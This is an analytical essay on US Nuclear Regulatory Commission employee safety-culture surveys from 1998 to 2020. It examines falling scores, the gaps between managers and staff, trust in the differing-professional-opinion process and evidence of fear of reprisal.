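The 2020 scores were lower than the 2015 scores in all 12 comparable categories, and significantly lower in nine. Human Capital, which covers how well the NRC recruits, develops and keeps its people, fell by 18 points to 41 per cent, the lowest score of any category. Management fell by ten points, and so did NRC Objectives and Strategic Plans, which includes whether employees understand the agency's goals and feel informed about its plans.

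The NRC Office of the Inspector General published the contractor's judgement that these were the largest declines between rounds in the series, but scores had mostly risen until 2009, so there were few earlier declines to compare them with. The fall was still large. The Human Capital score dropped as much in one round as the agency's most improved category had gained between 1998 and 2002.

Most of the damage also came late. Human Capital was 19 points lower than in 2012, so nearly all of its fall happened after 2015. The same is true of Management, which was 12 points below 2012. Some individual items fell further than their categories:

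| Item in 2020 | Change from 2015 | Change from 2012 | Gap to US national norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am sufficiently informed about the NRC's plans | −16 | −15 | −7 |
| Management decisions are consistent with the mission | −13 | −14 | −10 |
| I have the opportunity for personal development and growth | −7 | −7 | −8 |
| I have sufficient authority to do my job well | −4 | −5 | −4 |

The second item matters most for safety, because the NRC's mission is to protect the public. However, it does not show why an employee thinks that management's decisions do not fit the mission. She may think that managers are neglecting safety, wasting money on reorganisations, or moving people between jobs too often.

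The agency had also lost its lead over other employers. It scored significantly below the national norm in five of 11 categories, including Human Capital, by 18 points, and Organizational Change, by 16. It scored significantly below the research and development norm in five of 10 categories, and the largest gap was 14 points, in Management. Eleven years earlier, it had scored above both norms in every category that the contractor could compare.

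Engagement scored highest of any category, at 77 per cent, but it too had weakened. Five of the six questions in the engagement index scored significantly below the national norm. Willingness to recommend the NRC as a good place to work, which had risen sharply in 2005, was among the items that fell most.

### Safety, and what held up

The safety index also fell. Five of its nine items were significantly lower than in 2015, and six of the eight items with a 2012 score were significantly lower than in 2012. The items that had fallen most since 2012 were confidence that office and regional managers appropriately resolve the safety issues staff report to them, and the belief that the NRC's culture is conducive to raising safety and quality concerns. The contractor also highlighted a drop since 2015 in the share of staff who thought commitment to the agency's security mission was apparent in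 daily work.

These falls are harder to attribute to general discontent than a fall in, say, opinions of career prospects, because staff who are merely worried about promotion have no particular reason to doubt that their regional office fixes the problems they report. The index as a whole was still at 75 per cent or more, among the four highest categories. The 2020 results are evidence that staff had become less confident in how managers deal with safety issues, but not that most staff thought the agency unsafe.

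Employees remained positive about the people they worked with every day. They understood their own unit's goals, felt free to approach their supervisors and to disagree with co-workers, and thought their unit's work was good. Supervision was the only category that scored higher than in 2012, though the increase was not significant. Quality Focus, which covers whether people sacrifice quality to meet deadlines or serve a personal or political agenda, was nine points above the national norm. This was the agency's best result against the norm, even though fewer than half of the answers were favourable. The norm is low, apparently because employees in most organisations think people do sacrifice quality for these reasons.

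So respondents were unhappy mainly with management above their immediate supervisors. This is a reason to doubt that they were simply in a bad mood, which would probably have lowered their ratings of supervisors and colleagues too.

Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Nuclear Agency Workers Say Cost-Cutting Is Hurting Safety* (2020) went further than the results of the 2020 survey. Directly after stating that the inspector general had polled more than 2,100 employees, it cites a passage from the inspector general's report about "growing concerns" that the NRC had changed dramatically and for the worse. That passage summarizes interviews and focus groups that the contractor held before writing the questionnaire. The closest result from the poll itself is that 64 per cent of respondents chose the budget as one of their two main worries for the agency's future, which does not mean that they thought budget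 cuts had made reactors less safe. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC’s Inspector General issues report* stayed closer to the survey, reporting that results had declined in a number of areas while a few strengths remained.

### Managers and everyone else

The largest and most persistent differences in the surveys are between ranks. The Elevating Concerns category covers whether employees can bring problems to the attention of people above them. In 2012, 94 per cent of senior managers' answers in this category were favourable, compared with 70 per cent of non-supervisors' answers.

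The pattern dates from the first survey. The next table gives each group's favourable score for Management Leadership in the first three rounds, calculated from its published difference from the agency average.

| Round | Senior managers | Middle managers | Line managers | Non-supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 76% | 70% | 47% | 44% |
| 2002 | 82% | 78% | 58% | 50% |
| 2005 | 87% | 81% | 65% | 57% |

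The rows are only roughly comparable, but the groups within a row answered the same questions. The gap between top and bottom was 32 points in both 1998 and 2002 and 30 in 2005, so it hardly narrowed over seven years of rising scores. Line managers' scores were much closer to those of the staff they supervised than to those of the middle managers above them, and in 1998 ISR remarked on how abruptly opinion changed between the two levels of management. The senior groups were small, with 41 to 56 people, but a 30-point gap is far too large to be due to their size.

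The 2020 survey found something similar. Senior and middle managers scored significantly above the agency average in every category except Engagement, mostly by ten points or more. Non-supervisors scored below it in every category, although only two of those differences were significant. The differences look small because non-supervisors are most of the workforce and so largely determine the average. The contractor wrote that non-supervisors seemed to have "an altogether different view of the Agency" from management.

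The contractor has repeatedly said that gaps between ranks are common in government and in private firms. Such gaps can be expected because senior managers help make the decisions the survey asks about, know the reasons for them, and have benefited from the organisation. When they rate management, they are also partly rating themselves. A gap alone is therefore poor evidence that something is wrong at the NRC in particular.

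The remark does not excuse the size of the gap, because the contractor wrote in 2005 that it would expect single-digit differences for senior people and that differences as large as the NRC's were "unusual". Its reports do not give norms for each rank, so readers cannot check how unusual they were. Other organisations have the same problem, but the consequences can be worse at the NRC than at, for example, a retailer that might lose some sales. Suppose an inspector thinks it is pointless to take a worry about a valve to her division director, and the director believes that his staff tell him everything. He will not look for the worry, and the NRC might miss a defect in a reactor.

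Staff at GG-14, a grade near the top of the general pay scale, had the lowest average score of any grade in 1998 and were unusually negative again in 2002 and 2005. Employees in focus groups said GG-14 was the highest grade they could realistically hope to reach. In 2005, 35 per cent of people in this grade said that management did not trust the judgement of employees at their level. GG-13 and GG-14 were again the lowest-scoring grades in 2020, though by a smaller margin. Many of the complaints thus came from experienced staff who knew the agency well but had little hope of further promotion, which gave them a personal reason to be dissatisfied.

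### Offices, regions and inspectors

Differences between offices are less stable. In 2002 the Office of the Chief Information Officer scored 24 per cent on Management Leadership, 29 points below the agency average. By 2005 its successor, the Office of Information Services, had gained 28 points. The number of respondents rose from 63 to 148 over the same period, so some of the change may have come from different people answering.

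A region's scores can also fall quickly. Region IV, based in Texas, improved more than any other region between 1998 and 2002 and still scored significantly above the agency average in 2009. By 2012 its score for office and region management had dropped 22 points, far more than the agency's overall results would suggest. Region II scored above average in several categories in 2005 but significantly below average in some in 2020, when Region I was above average in 11 of 13 categories. Since regions do broadly similar work under the same national rules, these differences probably have a lot to do with local managers and events, though the survey cannot show which.

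The Office of Enforcement's low scores in 2020 deserve more attention than they received. The office, which deals with plants and other licensees that break the rules, scored below the agency average in every category and significantly below it in three, including the safety index. The contractor listed it among the offices with the least favourable results but did not explain why. It attributed the poor results of the Chief Financial Officer's staff to changes in three of their four senior executives while the survey was open, and also suggested that their jobs might not pertain directly to safety. That second explanation would hardly apply to enforcement.

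Engineers were significantly more favourable than average in many categories in 2009, but their results were mixed by 2020. In 2020, lawyers were the most favourable group and scientists the least. Scientists were below average in 12 of 13 categories, although only their eight-point gap on Supervision was significant.

Resident inspectors, the NRC's most direct source of information about the plants, did not differ significantly from other employees in 2015. That may only reflect how few of them there are. In 2020 they scored lower in ten of 13 categories, and in two of these, Management and Organizational Change, the gaps exceeded ten points and were significant despite the group's small size. The 2020 scores fit a concern that staff raised in focus groups a few months earlier, that new procedures would reduce the number of inspections. But the two categories cover how managers lead and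 introduce changes, so the inspectors may have objected to how the agency was making its reforms rather than to the reforms themselves.

### Explanations for the rise and the decline

The contractor attributed the high 2009 scores to the agency's growth during the nuclear renaissance, when it could attract and keep talented people. It then listed events that might have lowered morale: the 2011 accident in Japan, competition from natural gas, new senior leaders, reorganisations, and initiatives meant to make the agency more efficient. The NRC Office of the Inspector General gave similar context for the 2015 results and mentioned Project AIM, the workload-planning effort. These explanations are plausible, but they are not findings of the survey. It recorded opinions every few years while many things changed at once, so its results can only make some explanations seem more likely than others.

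Staff growth fits the results of the later surveys well. The number of employees invited to take the survey rose by more than a third between 2002 and 2009, and scores rose too. The number invited then fell by nearly a quarter between 2015 and 2020, when scores fell most. New recruits may also have raised the average a little, because employees in their first year were the most positive group in 1998 and 2002, though not in 2005. But growth cannot explain the first improvement, because almost every category improved significantly between 1998 and 2002 while the number invited fell by 145. That improvement may have been a recovery from the turmoil of the late 1990s, or a result of the sense of purpose after September 11. The contractor's explanation for the gains of 2005 and 2009 was that the NRC had acted on earlier results.

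The accident in Japan happened between the 2009 and 2012 surveys and could have contributed to the first decline. It is a poor explanation for the 2020 decline, most of which came after 2015, at least four years after the accident. It could still have had a delayed effect by discouraging new reactors and so shrinking the agency's budget and staff. Only 19 per cent of respondents in 2020 chose "nuclear events" as one of their two main worries. The coronavirus pandemic does not explain the 2020 decline either, because the questionnaire closed on February 28, before most American offices sent their staff home.

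There is more evidence for shrinking budgets and a shrinking workforce as an explanation for the decline. The budget was the most common worry in 2020, and 39 per cent chose "talent management issues". One would also expect fewer posts and promotions to lower scores for Human Capital, the category that fell most. But a smaller budget does not by itself explain why employees felt so much less informed about the agency's plans. Comments from the focus groups may help explain this. Participants complained that leaders changed jobs every 18 months or so, too often to build trust or understand the departments they ran, and leaders admitted that they had not clearly explained the need for so many changes.

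Of the possible explanations for the decline, the Risk Informed Initiative, which changed how staff review safety questions, would matter most for the public. Some focus group participants feared that it would reduce the agency's focus on safety, while most leaders thought it was a different way of working that was no riskier. Respondents chose it less often than any of the other four worries on the list, which suggests that it was not the main cause of the decline across the agency. This does not show that the fears were wrong, or that they were rare among the people best placed to judge, because many accountants, lawyers and administrators also answered the question and may have known little about safety reviews.

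The contractor noted that scores often fall in organisations going through major change, but said the 2020 declines were larger than it would typically expect, so this explanation does not account for all of the fall. The OIG could learn more by comparing offices that lost many staff with offices that lost few, or reviewers who had to use the new guidance with those who did not. If scores fell equally in both groups, the staff cuts or the guidance could not fully explain the decline. The contractor already breaks the results down by office, so the first comparison would need little more than staffing records, but the published summary does not include it.

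## Are NRC staff willing to raise differing views?

Most NRC employees say they can speak openly with the people they work with, and a smaller majority say they would file a differing professional opinion (DPO) in the right circumstances. Far fewer are confident that the DPO program works well or that using it would not hurt their careers. That confidence fell between 2012 and 2015 and had not recovered by 2020. The results do not show how many employees are afraid to disagree, mainly because so many answered "?" to the questions about consequences.

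### Four separate attitudes

The questionnaire covers four attitudes toward raising differing views: comfort in speaking, willingness to use a formal procedure, belief that the procedure works, and expectation of harm. The inspector worried about a backup pump, for example, may find it easy to tell her branch chief what she thinks but be unwilling to file anything formal. She may be willing to file but doubt that it would change the decision, or she may think the procedure works and still expect to lose a promotion for using it. Scores on the four attitudes differ so much that no single figure can represent staff's willingness to speak up.

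Employees are most positive about speaking up informally. In 2012, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, 72 per cent of answers on Elevating Concerns were favourable. Open, Collaborative Working Environment, which covers how comfortable employees are talking to different levels of management, scored 71 per cent, up 11 points since 2005, the largest gain of any category. In 2015, Elevating Concerns showed the biggest improvement since 2009, rising four points, while opinions of the formal Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) program worsened.

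The table gives the 2015 results for five items on the DPO program and one on retaliation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reported the 2015 scores and how far they were below those from 2012 and 2009. The figures for the earlier years come from adding these differences to the 2015 scores, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Item | 2015 | 2012 (implied) | 2009 (implied) |
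|---|---|---|---|
| I would be willing to use the DPO program in appropriate circumstances | 62% | 69% | 70% |
| The DPO program is effective | 47% | 51% | 53% |
| The DPO program functions properly | 37% | 43% | 41% |
| The DPO program has no negative effect on career development | 31% | 36% | 37% |
| Senior management supports the DPO program | 49% | 59% | 62% |
| My office or region management actively seeks to detect and prevent retaliation for raising concerns | 49% | 56% | not reported |

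The implied figures fit another account of the 2012 results. In *Chillin’ at the NRC* (2015), Dave Lochbaum, who wrote on nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, also gives 69 per cent for willingness to use the program. He adds that a slight majority thought it effective and that a growing minority thought it functioned properly.

Most of the fall came after 2012. Between 2009 and 2012, none of the five DPO items moved by more than three points, and one rose. Over the next three years all five fell, and belief in senior management's support fell furthest, by ten points. Employees had apparently become more doubtful that their leaders supported dissent, although the item does not show why.

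In 2015, 62 per cent of respondents said they would be willing to use the program, but only 31 per cent agreed that using it would not harm their careers. If every respondent answered both items, at least 31 per cent were willing to use the program without agreeing that it was harmless. Some of them may have been willing to accept the risk, and others may have had no opinion about the consequences. The willingness item is also easy to agree with because it is hypothetical and respondents decide for themselves which circumstances are "appropriate", so an engineer who would file only if she thought a reactor was about to fail could honestly agree with it.

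### The fall from 59 to 47 per cent

As noted earlier, a change of questions must explain part of the category's fall from 59 per cent in 2012 to 47 per cent in 2015. The likely cause is two questions in the 2012 version. Towers Watson's *2012 Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2012), a briefing for NRC staff, lists them as items on whether employees were aware of the DPO and non-concurrence procedures. About nine in ten were, which raised the category's average, although awareness of a procedure is not evidence that it is any good.

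A rough calculation supports this explanation. The 2012 scores for nine other items in the category, some of them implied by later reports, average about 52 per cent. Adding the two awareness items raises the average to about 59, which is the published category score. If the contractor dropped the awareness items in 2015, the change in questions accounts for about seven of the 12 points and a change in opinion for about five. The nine items may not be a complete list, and the 2015 description of the category still mentions awareness. But the five DPO items in the table average only 45 per cent in 2015, and including two items near 90 would probably have raised the category score above the published 47.

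### Negative reactions to dissent

Some of the sharpest falls in scores in the 2012 survey were on questions about how people who disagree are treated. The contractor asked whether, in the past year, respondents had heard of someone who experienced a negative reaction for raising a differing view related to the agency's mission. The NRC Office of the Inspector General warned that the agency was "losing significant ground" on negative reactions from senior management, supervisors and peers.

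According to Towers Watson, 51 per cent of answers about reactions from senior management were favourable, as were 51 per cent of those about supervisors, both down 13 points from 2009. For peers, the figure was 57 per cent, down ten points. The other answers fall into two groups, apparently from people who had heard of a bad reaction and people who did not know, but the briefing does not clearly label which is which. Either way, at least 20 per cent of respondents had heard of a bad reaction from senior management, and at least 20 per cent had heard of one from a supervisor.

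Some of the fifth of employees who answered unfavourably may only have heard about reprisals, without suffering or seeing any. If a branch chief shouts at one engineer and 40 colleagues hear about it, that one incident can produce 40 unfavourable answers. The questions also do not distinguish between a lost promotion and an irritable email. Still, such stories can discourage people who have never had a bad experience themselves, because an engineer deciding whether to object will probably consider what happened to the last person who did.

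Other results from the same survey were better. The ten items that had improved most since 2009 included the belief that non-concurrence is effective and the view that supervisors adequately explain how they resolve differing views. The share who agreed that "the truth can be taken up the chain of command without fear of reprisal" was 61 per cent, only about one percentage point lower than in 2009. So more employees seem to have heard of people getting into trouble, but their general view of the climate hardly changed. One possible explanation is that awareness of the procedures had also grown, along with the number of stories about them, but the survey cannot confirm this.

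The three-year drop on retaliation, from 56 to 49 per cent, is harder to explain by gossip. That item is about whether managers actively look for and prevent retaliation. Managers could do this without their staff noticing, which would make the score unfairly low. But an employee who fears reprisal is unlikely to feel safer because of protection she does not know about.

### Greater confidence among managers

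Managers think much more highly of the formal procedures than their staff do. In 2012, 86 per cent of senior managers' answers in the DPO/Non-Concurrence category were favourable, compared with 81 per cent of middle managers', 66 per cent of line managers' and 55 per cent of non-supervisors'. The 31-point gap between senior managers and non-supervisors was the largest in any of the 20 categories. The gap on Elevating Concerns was 24 points.

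Experience probably explains some of this gap. Senior managers are more likely to have dealt with a DPO or a non-concurrence, and they may know of cases in which the employee was heard and came to no harm. The non-supervisors include secretaries and accountants, who may never encounter either procedure. It would be fairer to compare senior managers with non-supervisory engineers, but the published results do not break down the scores by both rank and job.

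The gap still matters because senior managers have the most influence over whether the procedures change. A director who has seen several disputes end amicably has little reason to think the program deters people.

In 2020, non-supervisors scored significantly below the agency average in two categories, Differing Views Processes and Working Environment. Both are about speaking up, and Working Environment covers raising concerns and talking to managers.

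### What employees said in focus groups

The interviews and focus groups help explain why staff might be comfortable talking but reluctant to file a differing view. In 2015, some participants said employees could raise concerns with managers freely. Others said the agency strongly encouraged people to speak up but that doing so carried a stigma. Many thought that raising a concern put a person's career at risk, and that people could put their own success ahead of doing the right thing.

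Participants were particularly critical of non-concurrence. A majority thought it existed only to document disagreement and had no influence on the decision. They also thought that disagreeing with a manager could, and most likely would, affect their careers. Participants said there was no real way to give feedback anonymously and that employees would use non-concurrence only as a last resort. An engineer who believes this has little reason to file, since she would risk harming her career just to have her disagreement recorded. Even if she were protected from retaliation, her objection would have no more influence on the decision.

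Some participants welcomed the open door policy, and some of them believed that the differing views process had been revised and was no longer a problem. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* describes a group in one NRC region that met to discuss the 2009 survey and thought that not all managers really supported the policy.

With so few focus groups, "a majority of participants" could mean a few dozen people. The 2020 summary repeats much of the 2015 wording, including the remarks about stigma and a revised process that was no longer an issue. Employees may have made the same points, or the contractor may have reused its old text where it thought little had changed, so the repetition is weak evidence that opinion stayed the same.

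The 2020 summary contains some new remarks. Participants thought the formal procedures were less necessary where people trusted their local leaders, as in the regions. Some leaders believed that fear of reprisal was a concern of past years and that the issue now might be tighter schedules, which could lead to disagreements about safety risks. However, an NRC official recalled in a speech that, as early as the 2005 survey, some staff felt schedule pressure contradicted their job of raising safety issues. A reviewer who is free to object to a document may still feel unable to if her objection would make the whole team miss a deadline.

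### The 2020 results

According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, Differing Views Processes was among the categories whose scores fell least between 2015 and 2020. This is only mildly encouraging, because the category already had the lowest score in 2015, at 47 per cent, and in 2020 it was still below 50 per cent and significantly below its 2012 level. The report's text does not give the exact 2020 score, but if the questions stayed comparable, it must have been between 41 per cent, the lowest score of any category that year, and 47 per cent.

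Differing views also became the second strongest of three predictors of the safety index, after Management. Employees who doubted the procedures tended to rate safety at the agency lower, even after the model accounted for their views of management and of the agency's plans. As explained earlier, this key driver analysis does not show that better procedures would make the NRC safer, but it suggests that employees connect the procedures with safety.

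### Fear or unfamiliarity?

Critics of the NRC see these scores as signs of a chilled work environment, where people hold back safety concerns because they fear reprisal or expect no result. But the scores could also be low because few employees have been involved in a DPO, so many do not know how the program works.

The "?" answers give this second explanation a lot of support. Lochbaum provides the unfavourable shares for 2012, and subtracting these and the favourable shares from 100 leaves the approximate share of "?" answers:

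| Item in 2012 | Favourable | Unfavourable | "?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to use the DPO program | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| The program functions properly | 43% | about 10% | about 47% |
| The program has no negative effect on careers | 36% | 18% | 46% |

Most employees could say what they would do, but nearly half had no opinion on how the program worked or how it affected careers. About nine in ten employees knew the program existed, so those without an opinion lacked experience of it rather than awareness. The table shows that the "nearly one-fifth" mentioned earlier, who expected negative repercussions, are the 18 per cent from 2012, so that figure should not be compared with the 31 per cent of favourable answers from 2015.

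Differences between groups point the same way. The next table compares how some groups of employees scored three categories in 2012.

| Group | DPO/Non-Concurrence | Elevating Concerns | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 59% | 72% | 74% |
| Engineers | 63% | 74% | 75% |
| Administrative and support staff | 52% | 70% | 73% |
| Security staff | 52% | 67% | 67% |
| Grades GG-1 to GG-10 | 52% | 75% | 81% |
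| Less than one year's service | 56% | 83% | 93% |
| 25 years' service or more | 62% | 74% | 77% |

Administrative staff rated management about as highly as everyone else did, but scored the formal procedures seven points below the agency average. Employees in the lowest grades and the newest employees were especially pleased with management and still gave the procedures low scores. Many people in these groups probably had no reason to know what happens to someone who files a DPO, which is a more likely explanation for their scores than unusual fear of their managers. Lack of knowledge explains the security staff's scores less well, because they were low in most categories.

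Engineers are more likely to encounter the procedures in their work. Lochbaum cites an inspection report on the Oconee plant in South Carolina. Ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed it, and any of them could have recorded a non-concurrence instead of approving it. Engineers' greater familiarity with the procedures probably explains part of their higher score. But they were still far from unanimous in trusting the procedures. 37 per cent of their answers were not favourable, even though two easy questions about awareness had raised their average.

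Unfamiliarity is also a poor explanation for the fall in scores. According to Lochbaum, awareness of the procedures rose from 82 per cent in 2005 to 91 per cent in 2012, and employees are unlikely to have forgotten over the next three years what they knew about senior management's support for the program. Some who agreed in 2012 may have switched to "?" in 2015 because they had become unsure, but that would still be a loss of confidence.

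The results for individual offices are further evidence that unfamiliarity is not the whole explanation. Between 2009 and 2012 the score for DPO/Non-Concurrence fell by 12 points in Region IV and by 11 in the Office of Nuclear Material Safety and Safeguards. No other office or region in the published comparison fell by more than seven. These were also the two places where opinions of office or region management fell sharply, by 22 points in each. Staff there had the same formal procedures as staff elsewhere and are unlikely to have suddenly become less familiar with them. Their trust in the procedures probably depended on their trust in the managers who would handle a complaint. They may also just have been angry with those managers and marked down everything connected with them.

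In 2012, 18 per cent of respondents expected the DPO program to harm careers and 36 per cent did not, so one in three of those with an opinion expected harm. The 18 per cent amounts to roughly 540 people, if everyone answered the item. The fact that many of their colleagues chose "?" does not show that this group was uninformed, though some of them may have been going by rumour.

Unfamiliarity therefore probably explains much of why the scores are low and why support staff score so far below engineers. It does not explain the falls in scores, the results in the two troubled offices or the number of people who expected harm. The evidence fits an agency in which a substantial minority is afraid to use the formal procedures and a larger group does not know what would happen if it did. The OIG already has the data to separate the two, but it would need to publish the unfavourable and "?" answers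 for engineers, scientists and inspectors alone.

The more people notice a problem, the less it matters that a minority are afraid to file a DPO. Suppose each employee who sees a flaw has a 62 per cent chance of being willing to file. If only one person sees it, the chance that nobody is willing is 38 per cent. If five people see it and decide independently, that chance falls to 0.38⁵, or under 1 per cent. In practice the five would often work for the same managers and have heard the same stories, so their decisions would not be independent and the chance that none is willing would be higher. The calculation also assumes that people would act as they answered in the survey, when some would act differently, in either direction. Still, an agency where most staff are willing to file can miss a warning, particularly on specialised subjects that only one or two employees understand.

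### Lochbaum's comparison with troubled plants

Lochbaum argues that the NRC has a chilled work environment by the standards it applies to the industry. In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that the lid of the reactor vessel had seriously degraded. The owner had replaced the lid and made other repairs by late 2003, but the NRC kept the plant shut until the spring of 2004 because the company had not done enough to restore its safety culture. An outside firm had surveyed the plant's workers, and Lochbaum compares their answers with those of NRC staff in 2012.

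| Davis-Besse workers | NRC staff |
|---|---|
| 70% felt free to raise concerns to management | 69% were willing to use the DPO program |
| 21% disagreed that management did not tolerate retaliation | 18% expected the DPO program to harm careers |
| 67% believed management wanted concerns reported and listened | 61% thought people could take the truth up the chain without fear of reprisal |

The percentages are close, but the questions differ. Filing a formal challenge to an agency decision takes more determination than mentioning a concern to a manager, so if 69 per cent of NRC staff would do the first, an even larger share might do the second. The NRC could therefore be in better shape than Davis-Besse was. The third row has the opposite problem, because workers can believe that managers want to hear concerns and still fear reprisal from some of them. The table does not establish that staff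 at the two workplaces were equally discouraged from raising concerns, but it is a good reason to ask the NRC's employees the same questions that the plant's workers answered.

Lochbaum also counts 39 per cent of the agency's staff as not believing that the truth can safely reach the top. This is literally correct, since only 61 per cent agreed with the item on reprisal, but the 39 per cent includes everyone who answered "?". Lochbaum (2017) is less accurate, stating that 39 per cent felt unable to raise a safety concern to their supervisors without fear of retaliation. This counts people with no opinion as afraid and replaces the agency's whole chain of command with supervisors. Staff generally rated supervisors well, with 77 per cent of answers on Supervision favourable that year.

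In the same article Lochbaum notes that the NRC intervened at the San Onofre plant in California in 2010, after 25 per cent of workers who contacted the agency said they feared retaliation. The figure for the NRC's own workforce is higher, at 39 per cent, but the two figures don't show which workplace was more fearful. The San Onofre figure covers only workers who had gone to the regulator, while the NRC figure covers everyone who returned a general questionnaire.

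Apart from these comparisons, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) points out that several plants where managers ignored or retaliated against workers went on to have severe safety problems. The organisation also sees a chilled environment in the NRC's own study of reprisals. Even on a cautious reading, the survey gives that concern some support, because 18 per cent expected career harm and at least a fifth had heard of a bad reaction in the past year. Lochbaum's strongest complaint is that the NRC could keep Davis-Besse shut until its owner improved the culture there, but no outside regulator can suspend the NRC's work until the agency improves its own.

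## Does other evidence about the NRC agree with the surveys?

Other evidence mostly agrees with the surveys. A government-wide survey found that about as many NRC employees felt safe raising concerns as the OIG's survey did. Employees who have filed formal dissents report worse treatment than the staff-wide figures suggest, but there are so few of them that it is hard to generalise from their answers. Almost all of this evidence dates from before 2025, when President Trump ordered the NRC to reform its culture and decide on licences faster.

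### The NRC's study of reprisal

In January 2018 the NRC circulated among its staff a 100-page study of reprisal against employees who raise concerns or differing views about the agency's work. Lochbaum heard about it from several employees and requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. On June 27 the agency sent him a partly blacked-out version with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2018). *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) names the author as Renee Pedersen of the Office of Enforcement, who had managed the DPO and non-concurrence programs for many years and retired that month. A group that included the personnel, civil rights and legal offices and the staff union contributed ideas.

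Many of the study's numbers come from the OIG's own surveys, so on those points it is not an independent check. It also draws on older and smaller surveys. In a 1994 survey about the DPO process, 25 per cent of respondents thought the climate for using it was favourable, 40 per cent did not and 33 per cent had no opinion. Some called filing a DPO "suicidal to your career". Fear of dissent therefore predates the OIG's surveys. By the OIG's measure, it later eased. The share of employees who thought it safe to speak up rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015, with no significant change after 2009.

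According to the study, about 15 per cent of respondents in 2015 were unwilling to use the formal procedures, and 82 per cent of that group gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. That is about 12 per cent of all respondents, or roughly 300 people. Respondents who were unsure whether they would use the procedures were not asked why, so the number deterred by fear is probably higher.

A chart in the study helps to explain the fall in confidence between 2012 and 2015. When employees were asked whether the DPO program harms careers, the share answering "?" rose by five points, to 51 per cent, and the share answering favourably fell by the same amount. The share who expected harm therefore stayed at about 18 per cent, while more employees were unsure.

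The study's text appears to reverse this result. It states that about a third of employees believe the procedures have a negative effect on careers, when about a third believed that the DPO program has no such effect. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* similarly states that only 15 per cent of staff would be willing to use the DPO program, when about 15 per cent were unwilling. Both mistakes make the agency look worse than the survey did.

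The Office of Enforcement concluded that the data did not conclusively show pervasive reprisal or a chilled work environment, but that there was room for improvement. Lochbaum read the same data and thought a chilled environment was "crystal clear". They disagree mainly about what counts as a chilled work environment. The study defines a chilling effect as a perception that management suppresses or discourages concerns, or that raising them will bring reprisal, and a chilled work environment as one where this effect is not isolated. Lochbaum takes "not isolated" to mean that more than one worker has the perception. By that standard, almost any organisation with thousands of employees would have a chilled work environment, so the term would not be very informative.

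The NRC's rule of thumb for nuclear plants is more useful. When 20 per cent or more of a plant's employees indicate that they fear retaliation, the agency has historically considered that the plant's management may need to act. The Office of Enforcement put the equivalent figure for the NRC's own staff at about 20 per cent. The NRC was therefore at about the level where it would start asking a plant questions, but that level is well short of proof that a plant's workers are too frightened to report problems.

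### The government-wide survey

The US Office of Personnel Management runs the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) across the government. The NRC has taken part since 2002, and from 2015 to 2017 it added its own questions about differing views. The table compares FEVS results from the reprisal study with results for the closest items in the OIG's 2015 survey.

| Statement | Survey | Agreed |
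|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up in the NRC | OIG, 2015 | 77% |
| I can disclose a suspected violation of any law, rule or regulation without fear of reprisal | FEVS, 2017 | 75% |
| I can raise concerns or different opinions without fear of negative consequences | FEVS, 2017 | 69% |
| I can raise any concern without fear of retaliation | OIG, 2015 | 68% |
| The truth can be taken up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | OIG, 2015 | 64% |

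The results for the two statements about raising concerns in general differ by only a point, although different bodies ran the surveys and used different answer scales. The OIG's result is therefore unlikely to be due to its contractor's particular method. But both surveys were voluntary questionnaires for the same workforce, so both results could share a bias.

In 2017, about 400 of the 2,403 respondents (17 per cent) disagreed that they could raise concerns without negative consequences, down from 20 per cent in 2016. Agreement rose from 65 to 69 per cent. Some of this apparent improvement may have come from contented people who did not reply in 2016, because the response rate also rose, from 62 to 76 per cent. Agreement with the item on disclosing violations hardly changed. It was 75 per cent in 2014, 2015 and 2017, and 73 per cent in 2016.

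NRC staff were still more positive than most federal employees at that point. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *1st Level Subagency Comparison Report* (2016), 67 per cent felt encouraged to find better ways of doing things, compared with 58 per cent across the government. About 82 per cent had enough information to do their jobs well, compared with 70 per cent across the government. This fits the OIG's 2015 finding that the agency was still above the national norm in most categories.

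For later years, a ranking of federal workplaces uses FEVS data on engagement. In *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, a report for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, Lutz and Cole (2025) note that the NRC came first among medium-sized agencies between 2007 and 2010 but 23rd out of 26 in 2023. The first-place years coincide with the OIG survey's peak in 2009, and the low rank in 2023 suggests that morale did not recover after the decline the OIG found in 2020. However, a rank can also drop because other agencies improve, and engagement is not the same as willingness to dissent. The latest known NRC answers to the two FEVS questions about fear are from 2017, and there are no known results for the agency from 2025 or 2026.

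### The few who file

Unlike the State Department, the NRC publishes how often employees use its dissent procedures and how it resolves the cases, according to The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky*. Lochbaum worked out from the numbering of published case files that employees submit fewer than a dozen differing professional opinions (DPOs) a year. The workforce was about 3,700 in 2015, so fewer than one employee in 300 files a DPO in a typical year. This could mean that most disputes end informally or that most people with an objection keep it to themselves.

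The Office of Enforcement sent two anonymous surveys to employees who had used the procedures. The first went to people whose cases had closed by the end of 2013, and the second to people with cases from 2014 to 2016. The NRC blacked out the results in the copy it released in 2018, but some of them were apparently public already. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) gives these figures for employees who had filed formal objections:

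| What filers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| A poor performance review afterwards | about 75% |
| Exclusion from work activities | 63% |
| Being passed over for promotion | 25% |
| Verbal abuse by supervisors or colleagues | 25% |
| That their views were fully considered before a decision | 32% |

These are probably results from the first survey of people who had used non-concurrence, since the study lists the first three complaints in the same order, with the percentages blacked out. They are far worse than anything in the staff-wide surveys. But the first four percentages would be the same if only eight people had answered and six, five, two and two of them had said yes. Larger groups could also produce these percentages, so this shows only that very few people may have answered. Filers who felt badly treated may also have been keener to reply than those who had moved on.

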